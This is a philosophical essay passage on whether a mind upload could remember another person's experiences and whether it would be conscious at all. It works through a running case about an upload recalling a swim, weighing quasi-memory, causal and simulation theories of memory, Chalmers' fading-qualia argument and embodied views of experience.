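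He also asks how a person in such a case comes to know that anybody had the experience. Suppose you believe the official report that an unconnected nobody shot Kennedy, and a critic you trust tells you that the man who shot Kennedy was really a CIA agent. You still believe there was exactly one gunman, but your belief now rests on the critic's testimony as well as the report. When a technician tells the upload, "You are not the person whose past this memory comes from," she likewise implies that the memory does come from some person's past. The upload's belief that somebody swam then rests on her remark as well as on the recollection.

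This is a fair point about an upload that has only the trace. If it discovers only that Ada never swam, it cannot rule out that engineers made the scene up, so it should not conclude that anyone took the swim. Morgan does allow for a person whose apparent memories could be mistaken only because they came from someone else. If she knew this about herself, she could reasonably conclude only that "somebody was there". He adds that a man who knew enough about the button could just as reasonably conclude only that "somebody is in pain".

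The upload could meet that condition if it had good records of where its traces came from. Those records would identify the swimmer, and they would also be the upload's only justification for believing that a swimmer existed.

Everyone in this dispute assumes that "I" refers to the upload when the upload says "I swam". Léa Salje, in *Remember me?* (2024), questions the assumption with a case in which surgeons graft part of Earl's brain into Larry's. The graft carries Earl's memory of the coloured windows of the Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona. Larry has never been to Barcelona, but he wakes up and judges, "I was in the Sagrada Família." On the usual account "I" refers to whoever is thinking the thought, and Salje points out that this can mean at least three things:

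- **The person in whose awareness the thought occurs.** This is Larry. He is wrong about his own past, as Evans would say, and has not confused himself with someone else.
- **The person whose mental history gave the thought its content.** This is Earl, and since Earl was in the church, the judgement is true.
- **The person whose brain tissue sustains the thought.** This depends on whether the graft now belongs to Larry, still belongs to Earl, or has no single owner. If it has no single owner, "I" does not pick out one person, so Larry cannot have mistaken one person for another.

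Larry is never right, in any of these cases, that someone was in the church and wrong only about who it was. Salje therefore agrees with Evans that quasi-memory does not undermine memory's immunity to this kind of error. But because the explanation differs from case to case, she warns against treating the immunity as proof that memory is a direct way of knowing oneself.

Ada's upload received a copy and not a piece of Ben, which makes it harder to argue that any of its network belongs to him. But the content still came from Ben. If "I" refers to the person who supplied the content, the upload says something true about Ben when it says "I swam", although listeners would think it meant itself. Salje suspects that our concept of "I" doesn't determine whom the word refers to in such cases, since it developed among people who never faced them.

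### Schechtman's dilemma

The argument so far has concerned only the "I" in a memory. In a 1990 paper, *Personhood and Personal Identity*, Marya Schechtman argued that the same problem affects the rest of the memory. She began with three definitions, which Klein and Nichols quote. A person has a memory if she seems to remember an experience she had and believes it was hers. She has a delusion if she seems to remember an experience she did not have but believes it was hers. She has a quasi-memory if her apparent memory was caused in the right way and she holds no view about whose it is.

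Schechtman doubted that any state could fit the third definition and still do what Parfit needed. Suppose that technicians copy Ben's memory in full, including his recognition of a friend on the shore. The upload will then seem to recognise a woman it has never met. Removing the thought that the memory is its own does not help, because the sense of recognising her is still misleading. As Schechtman put it, "simply deleting the 'nametag' from a memory is not sufficient to make it nondelusional". The recognition would be correct if the upload were Ben, but assuming this brings personal identity back into a definition that was supposed to do without it.

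The technicians might instead leave out whatever is peculiar to Ben. The result could be accurate, but Schechtman replied that it would lack what makes genuine memory relevant to personal identity. Philosophy of Play's *Schechtman on Personhood and Personal Identity*, a set of notes on the paper, adds that an apparent memory with no associations to the rememberer's life would seem arbitrary.

"Delusion" is a strong word for the complete copy. An upload that has read the technicians' records does not believe that it knows the woman on the shore. It is more like someone who still sees two lines as unequal after measuring them and finding them the same. By Schechtman's definition, a delusion requires taking the experience to be one's own, so the informed upload has at most an illusion. Her argument about content still holds, because even a person who isn't fooled by an illusion may be unable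 to tell from it what the original was like.

### Ben's swim in Ada's mind

Suppose Ben is nearly two metres tall and has been afraid of deep water since he almost drowned at eight. During the cold swim, his friend Gwen stood on the jetty and shouted to him in Welsh to come back when he went out too far. Ada was a small woman with no strong feelings about water. She never met Gwen and knew no Welsh.

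Ben judged his distance from a buoy partly by the length of his arms, and the depth of the water by how far up his chest it came. The upload has a map of Ada's much shorter body, copied in the scan. If it interprets "two arm's lengths away" and "up to my chest" through that map, the buoy will seem closer and the water shallower than they were. The order of events could survive, and so could simple relations among the things Ben saw, such as the buoy being to the left of the jetty.

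For Ben, the worst moment came when the lake bed dropped away beneath him. The upload may experience this only as a change in the colour of the water. Technicians could try to copy the dread as well, but the upload would then be frightened without knowing why, whereas Ben knew what he was afraid of. To supply the reason, they would also have to copy his memory of nearly drowning, and perhaps of the summer holiday when it happened.

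Ben recognized Gwen on sight, without having to infer who she was, because he had known her for years. The upload lacks those years, so it recalls only a figure waving from a jetty. Her shout raises another difficulty, because people often remember what someone said but forget the sounds. If Ben's trace preserves only that Gwen told him to come back, it may depend on his knowledge of Welsh, leaving the upload with neither the words nor their meaning. If the trace preserves the sounds, the upload remembers the shout but cannot understand it.

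A fair amount still remains: cold grey water, someone on a jetty, possibly a noise, and a turn towards the shore. The cold would probably come across better than the fear, because Ada knew what cold water felt like from washing in it. The losses would also vary with the donor. If Ben had been Ada's twin brother and had grown up in the same house, she could have connected much more of his memory to her own. No one has performed such a transfer on people, so these are guesses about how much would be lost, but they follow from the fact that people use what they already know to understand what they see.

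Research on recall adds to the difficulty. Schechtman (2024), in *Personal identity and mental time travel*, reports that memory researchers now almost all agree that people reconstruct past events and rarely reproduce them exactly. For example, someone may remember a colleague being at a meeting she missed, because she is nearly always there. Ben would fill the gaps in his memory of the swim with what he knew of Gwen and the lake. The upload would have to fill them from Ada's life, perhaps with the pond in her local park or a swimming scene from a film. The two minds could therefore construct different scenes from the same memory trace, and neither would notice which parts it had supplied.

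Salje accepts that Larry would contribute to his apparent memory in this way, but replies that he contributes nothing to the bare claim that he was in the church, which depends entirely on Earl's visit. Similarly, Ada's life might supply the colour of the sky in the upload's memory of the swim, but it could not be the reason the upload recalls swimming at all.

### Bernecker's replies

Bernecker, in *Further thoughts on memory*, calls Schechtman's position constitutive holism, the view that a memory's content depends at least partly on its place in a wider psychology. He thinks amnesia and multiple personality disorder count against it. If a memory's content depended on the rest of a person's mind, we might expect someone who loses much of her past to find that her remaining memories no longer make sense, but this need not happen. Klein and Nichols make a related reply, citing their patient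 R.B., whose recollections were accurate but did not feel like his own.

These cases are only loosely similar to a transplant. A patient with amnesia usually keeps her language, her body and many of her fears, and she recalls her remaining memories with the brain that formed them. If Ben forgot who Gwen was, he would still be tall, fear deep water and understand Welsh. The clinical evidence counts against the extreme claim that every memory needs all the others, but we can learn little from it about a memory placed in a mind that never had most of what the memory depended on.

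Bernecker also has a rival theory of what fixes a memory's content. He is a content externalist, so he thinks the content of a mental state depends on how a person is related to her physical and social surroundings. On this kind of view, a recollection can be about Gwen because it originated with her, whatever the person recalling it associates with her. The upload's recollection of a waving figure would then be of Gwen, even though the upload might not recognize her in the street. This is a good answer to the objection that the copied memory is no longer about Ben's friend or Ben's lake. But it does not give the upload what Ben felt when he saw her there, and an objector may add that Ben stood in the right relation to Gwen and the upload never did.

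Bernecker concedes that some memories do not count as quasi-memories when someone else receives them, because they are no longer accurate. Ben's memory of his own state of mind, such as "I was afraid", was true of Ben but becomes false in the upload. The same goes for his memories of outward events in which he figures as "I". Bernecker thinks that memories of outward events that leave the rememberer out, such as mist lying on the lake, can in principle be transferred.

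Schechtman (2011), in *Memory and identity*, grants that some memories do not presuppose identity, but replies that Bernecker has not shown this of memories of one's own experiences, which are the ones that matter to theories of personal identity. Despite their dispute, both can allow that the mist in Ben's memory of the swim might transfer, and both doubt that the fear would. An upload might therefore learn about the weather from the memory, but learning what it is like to swim in a cold lake would require the part that is hardest to transfer.

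### One memory, a large block and a whole mind

Schechtman's dilemma is most serious when technicians copy a single trace. But she was arguing against a theory that uses quasi-memory to explain what makes someone the same person, and an upload that only wants to learn about Ben's morning needs less from a copied memory than that theory does. It can learn from a thin and partly false recollection if it knows which parts to discount. The upload knows that it was not the swimmer, but it would need a map of the lake or some other outside check to tell that it has misjudged the distance to the buoy.

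Technicians could reduce these errors by copying a large block of Ben's past, including the near-drowning, his years of friendship with Gwen and enough of his schooling to include the Welsh. The swim would then make sense to the upload much as it did to Ben, but the upload would also have two childhoods and two conflicting attitudes to deep water. Each addition makes the memory more like Ben's and leaves less reason to call the upload someone other than Ben. Eventually, by Shoemaker's rule, the upload's main history would be Ben's rather than Ada's.

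The argument from missing context mostly does not apply to an upload made by scanning a whole mind. The scan copies Ada's memory of falling from the apple tree along with her memory of the scraped knee, her cousin's version of the story, and everything else that gave the fall its meaning. A complete scan also avoids a practical problem that Schechtman raised against Bernecker. If the brain stores many memories on the same connections, it may be impossible to extract only a few of them. The upload does lack a body like Ada's, which matters if remembering a fall requires a body. Otherwise, Schechtman's argument gives no reason to think that the upload's memory of the fall has lost any content.

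The circularity objection remains. If the upload is not Ada, its first-person recollection of the fall is false about itself, however complete the copy. Tyler Burge argued that quasi-memory could not remove this circularity, because a mind needs some *de se* attitudes, which refer to the thinker as herself.

Shoemaker answered with a story about people who are psychologically like us but split in two at the age of twenty-one. Only one offshoot is allowed to live. Suppose the survivor is a new person, not the one who split. He can still finish a letter that the original began, and he is as entitled as any of us would be to rely on what he recalls of writing it. Shoemaker called the original's career and the survivor's together a "quareer". He held that attitudes tied to a mind's quareer would serve equally well wherever Burge thought the mind needs attitudes tied to its own career.

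Someone who believes that Ada died in the scan can still say that her life and the upload's form one quareer. On this view, the upload's thought "I fell out of the apple tree" is false if "I" means the new individual. But the upload could instead think that the fall belongs to this quareer, which is true and supports the same conclusions about trees and broken branches. It could not truly think the same about Ben's swim, because Ben's life is not an earlier part of that quareer.

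Shoemaker also argued that one can answer the circularity objection without quasi-memory. Whether a state is a memory depends partly on what it does over the life of the person who has it, and how long that person lasts depends partly on what such states do. He therefore proposed a "package deal" that defines memory and personal identity together. Hamilton, who rejects quasi-memory, likewise holds that the two concepts are interdependent and that neither is more basic. If they are right, Ada's upload cannot first establish that it remembers the apple tree and then infer that it is Ada. It would need a single account of what it takes for a person to last and for a memory to be hers, and would have to ask whether a scan and a computer can satisfy both parts.

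## The view that remembering needs no past experience of one's own

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian doubts that genuine remembering has to begin with an experience. Shoemaker and Parfit thought one person could quasi-remember another's experience, and their critics thought such a state would be defective, but both sides accepted that genuine remembering does begin with one. Michaelian holds that to remember is to imagine the past reliably, and in the latest version of his view a person can remember something that happened only to somebody else. If he is right, Ada's upload might remember Ben's swim without having a memory trace of it. He developed his view in opposition to the causal theory of memory, which most philosophers of memory still accept in some form.

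### The causal theory

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher gave the causal theory its standard form in a 1966 paper called "Remembering". Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote its three conditions. In simpler words, someone remembers a thing if and only if:

1. she now represents it, within certain limits of accuracy;
2. she observed it, if it was public, like a car accident, or it was hers, if it was private, like an itch; and
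3. her experience of it helped to produce a state in her, or a series of states, which later helped to produce what she now represents.

People can represent the past by describing it, picturing it or painting it. None of the conditions requires them to know that they are remembering. Martin and Deutscher imagined a painter who agrees to paint an imaginary scene. He paints a farmyard in great detail and believes he made it up, but his parents recognise it as a place he saw once as a child. Martin and Deutscher thought he must be remembering it, because nothing else would explain the likeness. An upload that took Ada's fall from the apple tree for a daydream could be remembering in the same way. Michaelian and Robins (2018) report in *Beyond the Causal Theory?* that Dorothea Debus disagrees about the painter. She thinks a memory is genuine only if the person is disposed to take it into account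 when judging what happened, and the painter is not.

Michaelian and Robins explain the third condition with the example of a man called Roger, who goes to a magic show and later has an accident that erases all memory of his past. He begins to make up stories, and one of them happens to match the show in every detail. Roger was at the show and his story is accurate, but he does not remember the show, because seeing it had no effect on the story.

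A causal link between a past experience and a present belief about it is not enough for remembering. Someone who forgets an event and then hears about it from a friend he once told has only relearned it. Martin and Deutscher therefore required the link to run through a memory trace in the person who remembers.

The trace must also supply the content of the memory. A hypnotist at the show might have left Roger so suggestible that he accepts whatever his friend Lane says about it. The show would have changed Roger, and the change would help to explain his belief, but the details would all come from Lane. To exclude such cases, Martin and Deutscher required the trace to be a "structural analogue" of the thing remembered. They meant only that the trace has at least as many features as there are details the person can accurately report. Lane may still prompt Roger, as long as a trace of the show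 also helps to produce his memory.

Martin and Deutscher did not think the memory trace had to be inside the body. A student who burns chemical formulae into his palm with a hot needle, and reads them by touch in the examination, keeps the whole causal chain within his body but doesn't remember what was in the textbook. They also imagined creatures that receive a factory-made metal box at birth and can remember nothing when separated from it. When connected to the box, the creatures remember as people do, without consulting it. If this is possible, the causal theory gives no reason to deny that an upload remembers merely because its traces are in a computer.

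### Recall as reconstruction

Since Frederic Bartlett's 1932 book on remembering, psychologists have found that recall is more like putting a scene together from pieces than reading a seal pressed into wax or playing a gramophone record, as people have long described it. In one common experiment, people study a list of related words such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", and many later remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. In another, researchers ask adults to imagine having been lost in a shopping mall as children, and some come to "remember" it, although it never happened. Sutton and Windhorst also cite work by Michael Ross and colleagues on how people recall their former selves. Those who want to have been consistent make the past resemble the present, while those who want to have improved exaggerate the difference.

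Reconstruction can also correct a memory. In an example from Sutton and Windhorst, a witness sees a green car crash in poor light and remembers it as blue. Someone she trusts tells her that it was green, and in time she remembers a green car. Her memory became more accurate when a detail from a conversation replaced one from her own experience, even though only the detail from experience had the causal history that causal theories of memory require.

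Another difficulty is that traces may not correspond one-to-one with events. Langland-Hassan's *Propping up the Causal Theory* discusses the criticism that many past experiences can shape a single trace. Ben has swum in the lake more than once. What technicians copy as the trace of the cold swim may combine the grey water of that morning with a jetty remembered from several summers, so it may be unclear which swim the upload recalls.

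Causal theorists have responded by weakening the causal requirement. Michaelian himself proposed in 2011 that recall may add new content as long as some of the content comes from the original experience, and Sarah Robins has defended a similar theory. By this standard, Ben remembers the cold swim even if the sky he recalls comes from another day. The experiments do not refute this version, because a person can get some details wrong, or pick them up elsewhere, while the rest of the memory still comes from the event.

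### Remembering as imagining

Michaelian came to think that his compromise was "hopelessly vague", since nobody could say how far a memory may depart from the experience. In *Mental Time Travel* (2016) he replaced it with the simulation theory. Rivadulla-Duró (2022), in *The Simulation Theory of Memory and the phenomenology of remembering*, gives its two conditions. A person remembers an episode if and only if:

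1. she now has a representation of it; and
2. a properly functioning episodic construction system produced the representation, while aiming to represent an episode from her personal past.

The episodic construction system is the part of the mind thought to build imagined scenes of every kind, including next summer's holiday and the party one decided not to attend. It functions properly only if the scenes it builds of the past tend to be mostly accurate. Michaelian uses this reliability requirement to distinguish remembering from confabulation, in which people make up "memories" that they sincerely believe, sometimes after a brain injury.

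The main evidence for the theory comes from psychological research on mental time travel. Tulving's patient K.C., who could not recollect any event in his life, could not picture what he would be doing the next day either. Brain imaging shows considerable overlap between remembering past events and imagining future ones. When Ada imagined next week's dinner, she used pieces of earlier dinners, and nothing in the scene could have come from the dinner itself. Michaelian argues that if the same system works the same way for the past, a remembered scene need not contain anything that came from the remembered event.

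That inference goes further than the evidence. A printer produces photographs and drawings by the same process, but only a photograph must originate in the scene it shows. Likewise, one brain system might produce both memories and fantasies, and the difference between them might still lie in where the material came from. Michaelian's stronger argument is that there is no natural place to draw a line, because a recollection may owe most, a little or none of its content to the event while the system does exactly the same thing each time. A causal theorist can accept this and reply that the difference between memory and fantasy was never supposed to lie entirely inside the system.

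Rivadulla-Duró illustrates how much the simulation theory counts as remembering with the case of Felicia, who goes to the circus at six and loses every memory of it in an accident. Years later her brother describes the visit. She forgets that he told her, and one day the trapeze artist and the mixed smell of popcorn and animals come to mind. Causal theorists would say that she has relearned about the visit, but on the simulation theory she remembers it. She would also remember it if she had been two at the time, too young to count as having experienced the circus.

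If remembering is a kind of imagining, Felicia needs some way to tell her memories from her daydreams. Michaelian answers that memories come with a feeling of remembering, which arises when the system classifies a scene as being about oneself, in the past, and actual. Rivadulla-Duró objects that Felicia can choose to imagine herself at six, riding the circus elephant. That scene is about herself and in the past, so only whether it is classified as actual can distinguish it from a memory, and Michaelian has not explained how the system makes that classification. An upload with donors would rely heavily on it, since a scene invented by an engineer might be just as vivid as one from Ada's childhood.

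### Whether the past must be one's own

Salvador Dalí claimed in his autobiography to remember life in the womb "as though it were only yesterday". McCarroll (2020) uses the claim against Michaelian's simulation theory in *Remembering the Personal Past*. Dalí was imagining events from his own past, and he had no obvious disorder of memory. If he had heard enough about the womb to imagine it accurately, the theory seems to imply that he remembered it.

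McCarroll thinks the simulation theory also fails to explain ordinary forgetting. A woman who has photographs of a party and a sister who talks about it has all she needs to imagine the party, so on this theory she should be able to remember it, however long ago her own memory trace disappeared. Infantile amnesia makes the problem worse. Adults recall almost nothing from before the age of about two to four, and rodents show a similar gap, which suggests that immature brains store information differently. This gap is easy to understand if remembering requires a stored trace, but McCarroll asks why so few people remember being babies if a well-informed imagination is enough.

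He then moves the case back to conception. A man might imagine his own conception accurately, but he was not yet there to experience it. He could imagine a stranger's conception just as accurately. McCarroll concludes that without someone who had the experience, nothing makes the memory personal.

Michaelian replied in *Radicalizing simulationism* that his theory can explain infantile amnesia but cannot rule out memories from before birth. Imagination needs material, which usually comes from traces, though the theory does not always require them. Most adults cannot reliably construct the scene of their first birthday because they have few usable traces of it and their relatives have seldom told them enough to compensate.

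This reasonably explains why such memories are rare, but it fits less well with how people talk about events they know only from others' stories. Someone who has often heard about her own birth in detail will usually say that she has been told about it but doesn't remember it. Michaelian would have to say that her mental picture is still too unreliable to count as a memory, or that she is sometimes remembering without realising it.

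Michaelian could have answered the objection about memories from before birth by requiring that the person had experienced the event. But the reason for adding this requirement would be that Dalí's claim seems absurd, and it seems just as absurd that Roger could remember the magic show through a lucky story. Anyone who gives weight to both reactions ends up with a causal theory again. So Michaelian instead dropped the requirement that the event belong to the personal past. On this view, called radical simulationism, to remember is simply to imagine an event from the past, no matter whose past it was.

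### A definition of memory that leaves the person out

In the master's thesis *Identity-Less Personal Past*, Vanbeveren-Lee (2025) uses this conclusion to answer an objection of Butler's, although it may look like a good reason to reject the theory. Butler objected that memory cannot explain personal identity because memory already presupposes identity. The objection applies as long as remembering requires that the same person had the experience, and Vanbeveren-Lee argues that it applies equally to any simulation theory that keeps this condition. Michaelian's original theory has a related problem, because we have to know which past is a person's own before we can say that the person is remembering. Radical simulationism defines remembering without referring to the person's own experience or past, so one can use memory in this sense to explain identity without circularity.

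The escape is genuine, but it makes memory much less useful for Locke's purpose, which was to mark out which past actions are a person's own. Memory can't do this if a historian can remember Caesar crossing the Rubicon by imagining it reliably. Vanbeveren-Lee combines the theory with perdurantism, the view that a person consists of successive temporal parts, as a film consists of frames. Something more than remembering must then determine which parts belong to one person. Otherwise, Ben on the morning of the swim would become a part of Ada's upload as soon as the upload remembered the swim.

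An exchange in 2025 clarified that the two camps disagree about whether remembering requires the right causal connection to the past experience. Felipe De Brigard's *Simulationism and Memory Traces* (2025) describes causal theorists as committed to traces that preserve content, and the simulation theory as making traces unnecessary. De Brigard, who had treated remembering as a kind of hypothetical thinking, hoped to end the conflict with a new account of traces that fits the evidence for reconstruction. Michaelian, Álvarez and Openshaw (2025), in *Is De Brigard a simulationist?*, reply that this would not do so. Simulation theorists already accept that traces exist, and use them to explain forgetting, while most causal theorists already accept that recall is constructive. De Brigard has not said whether remembering requires the causal connection.

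Examining the network of Ada's upload therefore cannot settle whether the upload needs Ben's trace in order to remember, even if both sides agree that the trace is there and shapes what the upload recalls. De Brigard has also come to doubt that a single system produces every kind of imagined episode, although he thinks that recollection and some kinds of imagining both depend on a healthy hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. If he is right, Michaelian's argument from shared machinery is somewhat weaker.

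### The swim as a trace, a diary and an invention

If technicians copy Ben's trace of the cold swim exactly, the upload represents the swim using a trace that Ben's experience helped to produce. The example of the metal boxes suggests that the computer is no obstacle. But the causal theory's second condition fails, because Ben, not the upload, observed the lake and felt the cold. The third also fails, because it requires the trace to come from the rememberer's own experience. On the causal theory, then, the upload does not remember the swim. If both conditions required only somebody's experience, and allowed the trace to pass from one mind to another, the upload would meet them, and its state would be very close to Shoemaker's quasi-memory. The upload's recollection of the apple tree can meet all three conditions if the upload is Ada.

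Michaelian's original theory also doesn't count the upload as remembering the swim. It requires the upload's construction system to aim at representing an event from the upload's own past, which contains no such swim. A system that aims at Ben's past instead doesn't meet this requirement. On radical simulationism, the upload can remember the swim if the process is reliable, but an exact copy of Ben's trace doesn't guarantee reliability. The upload still has to build the scene, and it may judge Ben's distances by the length of Ada's arms. To find out whether uploads get most things right when they work from donors' traces, technicians would have to check many such recollections against what happened.

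Openshaw suggests that simulation theorists describe the process of remembering, whereas causal theorists explain which event a memory refers to. If so, the upload might be doing just what Ben does when he thinks back to that morning, and the copied trace might explain why its thought is about Ben's swim rather than some other cold swim.

Suppose the trace is lost but Ben's diary survives. The upload reads the entry, forgets having read it, and later recalls a swim in grey water with a woman shouting from a jetty. Causal theorists would call this relearning, and would say the same of Ben if he had lost his own trace and depended on the diary. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, also wanted to distinguish relearning from remembering, and proposed that someone who remembers must contribute some of the content herself. The upload meets this condition if it fills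 out the entry with Ada's images of lakes, but not if it merely repeats the diary. Álvarez goes further, arguing that if simulation theorists are right about testimony, some relearning is remembering.

Radical simulationism therefore implies that the upload can remember the swim from the diary, just as people can remember through some vicarious memories, which are vivid recollections of events that others have told them about. Whether the upload remembers would depend largely on how Ben wrote. If the entry read "Cold. Gwen shouted. Turned back at the buoy," the upload would get the main events right but guess at nearly everything it seemed to see. Three careful pages would leave less to guess. This dependence on Ben's habits as a diarist is strange, but a radical simulationist has to accept something like it.

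In the last case, engineers invent a swim for the upload, and by chance it matches Ben's. A causal theorist would treat this like Roger's lucky story. Michaelian calls such a case veridical confabulation, meaning an accurate scene produced by an unreliable process. But the upload's construction system might be working perfectly on the material the engineers gave it, and Michaelian's 2016 writings differ on how to classify such cases. In his article on confabulation, he says that if someone in a lost-in-the-mall experiment really had been lost, the result would be an accurate confabulation. In a passage from his book that McCarroll quotes, he describes a man in such an experiment who was in fact lost as a small child, too young to experience it, and says that the man "simply remembers the episode".

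The engineers are in the same position as those experimenters. Michaelian has since considered adding a condition that excludes luck, and he seems to need one. If Ben had stayed in bed that morning, the upload would still recall the same swim, so the upload can't learn what Ben did from that recollection. But the copied trace and the diary would both have been different, so an upload can learn what happened at the lake from either, whether or not anyone calls the result remembering.

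## The dispute over whether experience needs a body and a world

Ada's upload might feel nothing when it recalls the cold swim, whether or not that recall counts as remembering. A weather model can simulate a storm accurately while nothing in the computer gets wet, and the upload might likewise describe the lake accurately without experiencing the cold or the grey water. This doubt arises because the upload runs on a computer and has no senses or body. Philosophers who hold the functional view think that experience depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so a computer with the right organisation would feel what the brain felt. On the embodied view, experience depends on a continuing exchange with a body and its surroundings, which the upload lacks.

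### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

The best-known argument for the functional view is in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers argued that if a system has experiences, any system with the same organisation, in enough detail, has experiences exactly like them, whatever it is made of. He called this the principle of organizational invariance. By organisation he meant what parts there are, what states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on any input. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since Ada asleep does not have the same experiences as Ada awake.

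The argument starts by supposing the opposite. Imagine a silicon duplicate of a man's brain, with the same organisation but no experience at all, and then turn the man into the duplicate in small steps:

1. Surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did.
2. They replace a neighbouring neuron and wire the two chips together directly.
3. They continue until no neurons remain. The man behaves normally throughout, because each chip does its neuron's job.
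4. He had vivid experiences at the start and has none at the end, so his experience must either have vanished at a single step or faded gradually.

If the man's experience vanished at a single step, swapping one neuron could switch a whole field of experience on and off, and no known law of nature works that way. Suppose instead that it faded gradually. Halfway through the replacement, the man is at a basketball game, where he sees the players' bright red shirts as pale pink and hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble. Yet he says and sincerely judges that the shirts are bright and the noise is deafening. He is awake, attentive and rational, but wrong about almost everything he feels. Chalmers thought it far more plausible that the man's experience never faded, in which case the silicon duplicate has experiences too.

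John Searle had imagined such a patient differently. The patient realises that he is going blind, but hears his own voice tell the doctors that he sees a red object. Chalmers replied that the patient's horror would be a new thought that nothing in his head could produce, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did. Some real patients deny that they are blind, but brain damage has impaired their reasoning, whereas the man at the basketball game reasons normally.

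This leaves open whether the duplicate's experiences might differ from the man's, so that it sees blue where he sees red. Chalmers therefore added a second argument. If surgeons turned the man into the duplicate by replacing a tenth of his brain at a time, at least one replacement would have to change the colour he sees noticeably. The surgeons could build that tenth as a spare silicon circuit and fit a switch between it and the man's own neurons. Each time they flipped the switch, the apple in front of him would look blue instead of red, or red again, but he would notice nothing because his brain's organisation would be the same either way. Chalmers found this even harder to believe than the fading.

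Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, answers that introspection could well miss a real change in such a case. This objection is serious because the surgeons designed the circuit to preserve all the man's judgements, so he would report no change even if his experience changed. People generally notice large changes in their experience, but nobody has rewired their brains in a way that would hide one. Chalmers offered the argument as a case for plausibility, not as a proof.

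Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, distrusts gradual arguments in general. His example is water, which stays liquid as it cools degree by degree from twenty degrees, and then freezes. He was answering Ray Kurzweil's claim that a man would remain the same self as devices replaced his body bit by bit, but the example could equally apply to experience. Chalmers replied to examples of this kind that sudden changes elsewhere in nature come from many gradual ones, with stages in between, as when a pond is half frozen. If experience disappeared in the same way, there would again be a stage at which the man had faded experiences.

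Hauskeller's main complaint is that nobody has evidence that a functional copy of a brain would be conscious, since every mind we have met belongs to a living body. He regards this as an empirical question that someone might settle by building an emulation, but it is hard to see how. A working emulation of Ada would say it was conscious whether or not it was, because Ada would have said so.

Özkural (2018) takes an intermediate position in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* He thinks an upload would probably have some experience, but with a different "texture", because a computer's physical states are unlike a brain's. The upload would re-enact its memories in the new texture, so it would not remember how things used to feel. Ada's upload might recall washing in cold water and never discover that cold had once felt different. Özkural points out that drugs and anaesthetics alter experience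 by altering the brain's chemistry, and asks whether the chemistry is part of the experience. But these substances also alter how neurons signal, so the functional view predicts the same effects.

An upload does not have a separate chip for each neuron, but Chalmers extended his argument to cover such cases. He imagined tiny people doing the neurons' jobs, then each taking over more neurons and keeping written records of their states, until one person did all the work. He thought the system would still have experiences, provided that the records affected one another as the neurons had. Ada's upload resembles this last stage, with processors in place of the person. Readers who accept the argument about chips may well hesitate here, because it is less clear that written records affect one another at all when a person does all the updating.

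Chalmers kept the system connected to a body throughout the replacement, so the man at the basketball game always has eyes and ears. Even if the argument succeeds, it follows only that the upload feels whatever Ada's own brain would have felt in the same state, with no signals from its sensory nerves and no body to move. The argument doesn't establish that a mind without a body has experiences.

### The roadmap's simulated body

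Engineers would have to decide early how much of a body to build. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) described a complete system with three main parts: a brain emulator, a body simulator and an environment simulator. When the emulated brain sends a command to reach for a cup, the body simulator turns it into movement, the environment simulator calculates what the hand touches, and the body simulator sends the resulting nerve signals back to the brain. The emulated brain could instead control a robot, or a biological body with electronic connections to its nerves.

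They did not think a first emulation would need all this. They assumed that accurate behaviour would require modelling only the brain and some parts of the body, and wrote that bodies and worlds are needed only where the brain depends on them to keep working in the short term. In the long term, especially for human minds, they thought a body and communication with others would be important. They cited a 1966 report that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days.

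A simulated body would have to supply more than sights and sounds. The brain also responds to nutrients, hormones, salt and dissolved gases in the blood, which is how people feel hungry or thirsty. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the body contains about 2,000 to 2,500 such small compounds, whose levels mostly change over seconds or longer, so modelling them would be simple compared with modelling the brain. The upload would also need the spinal cord, which holds some of what a person has learned about controlling her body. If technicians scanned only Ada's brain and attached a standard cord, the upload might spend months of its own time almost paralysed while it relearned to move. The cord has only about 13.5 million neurons, so scanning it too would add little work.

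They suggested testing a simulated body by connecting a real animal to it and seeing whether the animal was fooled. If it was, that would be good evidence that the body supplied the right signals. It would not settle whether a body is part of what makes experience possible or only helps keep a brain in working order. The workshop behind the roadmap deliberately left the philosophy of mind aside.

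### What a brain in a vat would need

Philosophers often imagine a brain in a vat while a supercomputer stimulates its nerves, and many assume it would have experiences just like an ordinary person's. In *Embodiment or Envatment?*, Cosmelli and Thompson (2010) asked what the vat would have to do.

To keep the brain alive, the vat would have to adjust blood flow from moment to moment, delivering more wherever neurons became more active. The brain normally also controls its own sugar supply by triggering the release of hormones from the adrenal glands, so the vat would have to respond to those signals too. To make the brain see a room, the supercomputer would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the eye movements that the brain was commanding. It could not prepare the signals in advance, because most of the brain's activity starts within the brain. Cosmelli and Thompson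 concluded that any working vat would be a substitute body, with the brain and the vat regulating each other.

They took this to support the enactive approach, a version of the embodied view on which the whole living system has experiences, not the brain alone. In a second paper, *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2012), Thompson and Cosmelli separated being conscious at all from having a particular experience, such as seeing a face. Neuroscientists have linked particular experiences to activity in particular parts of the cortex, but in subjects who were already awake and aware. Being conscious at all seems to depend on deeper structures, such as the brainstem, which also regulate the body. If that is right, Ben's trace might determine what a conscious upload would experience on recalling the swim, but the upload might lack whatever makes someone conscious at all.

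Much of what the vat has to do is irrelevant to an upload, which needs no blood or sugar. The point about regulation is harder to dismiss, because what the blood brings to neurons affects how they fire. A faithful model of Ada's brain therefore has to include those influences or replace them, as Sandberg and Bostrom recognised.

A brain could need a body without the body being part of what experience consists of. A television needs electricity, but the power station is not part of the picture. The philosopher Ned Block made this sort of objection to an earlier enactive theory. He argued that the body affects experience by affecting the brain, and that the right brain activity would be enough for the experience, whatever caused it. Cosmelli and Thompson answer that brain and body are so entangled that nobody yet knows how to separate what causes experience from what it consists of. They are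 right that nobody knows, but this is equally a reason not to assume that experience consists partly of the body. In the later paper they accept that the character of an experience might depend on brain states alone, even if nobody could explain those states without mentioning the body.

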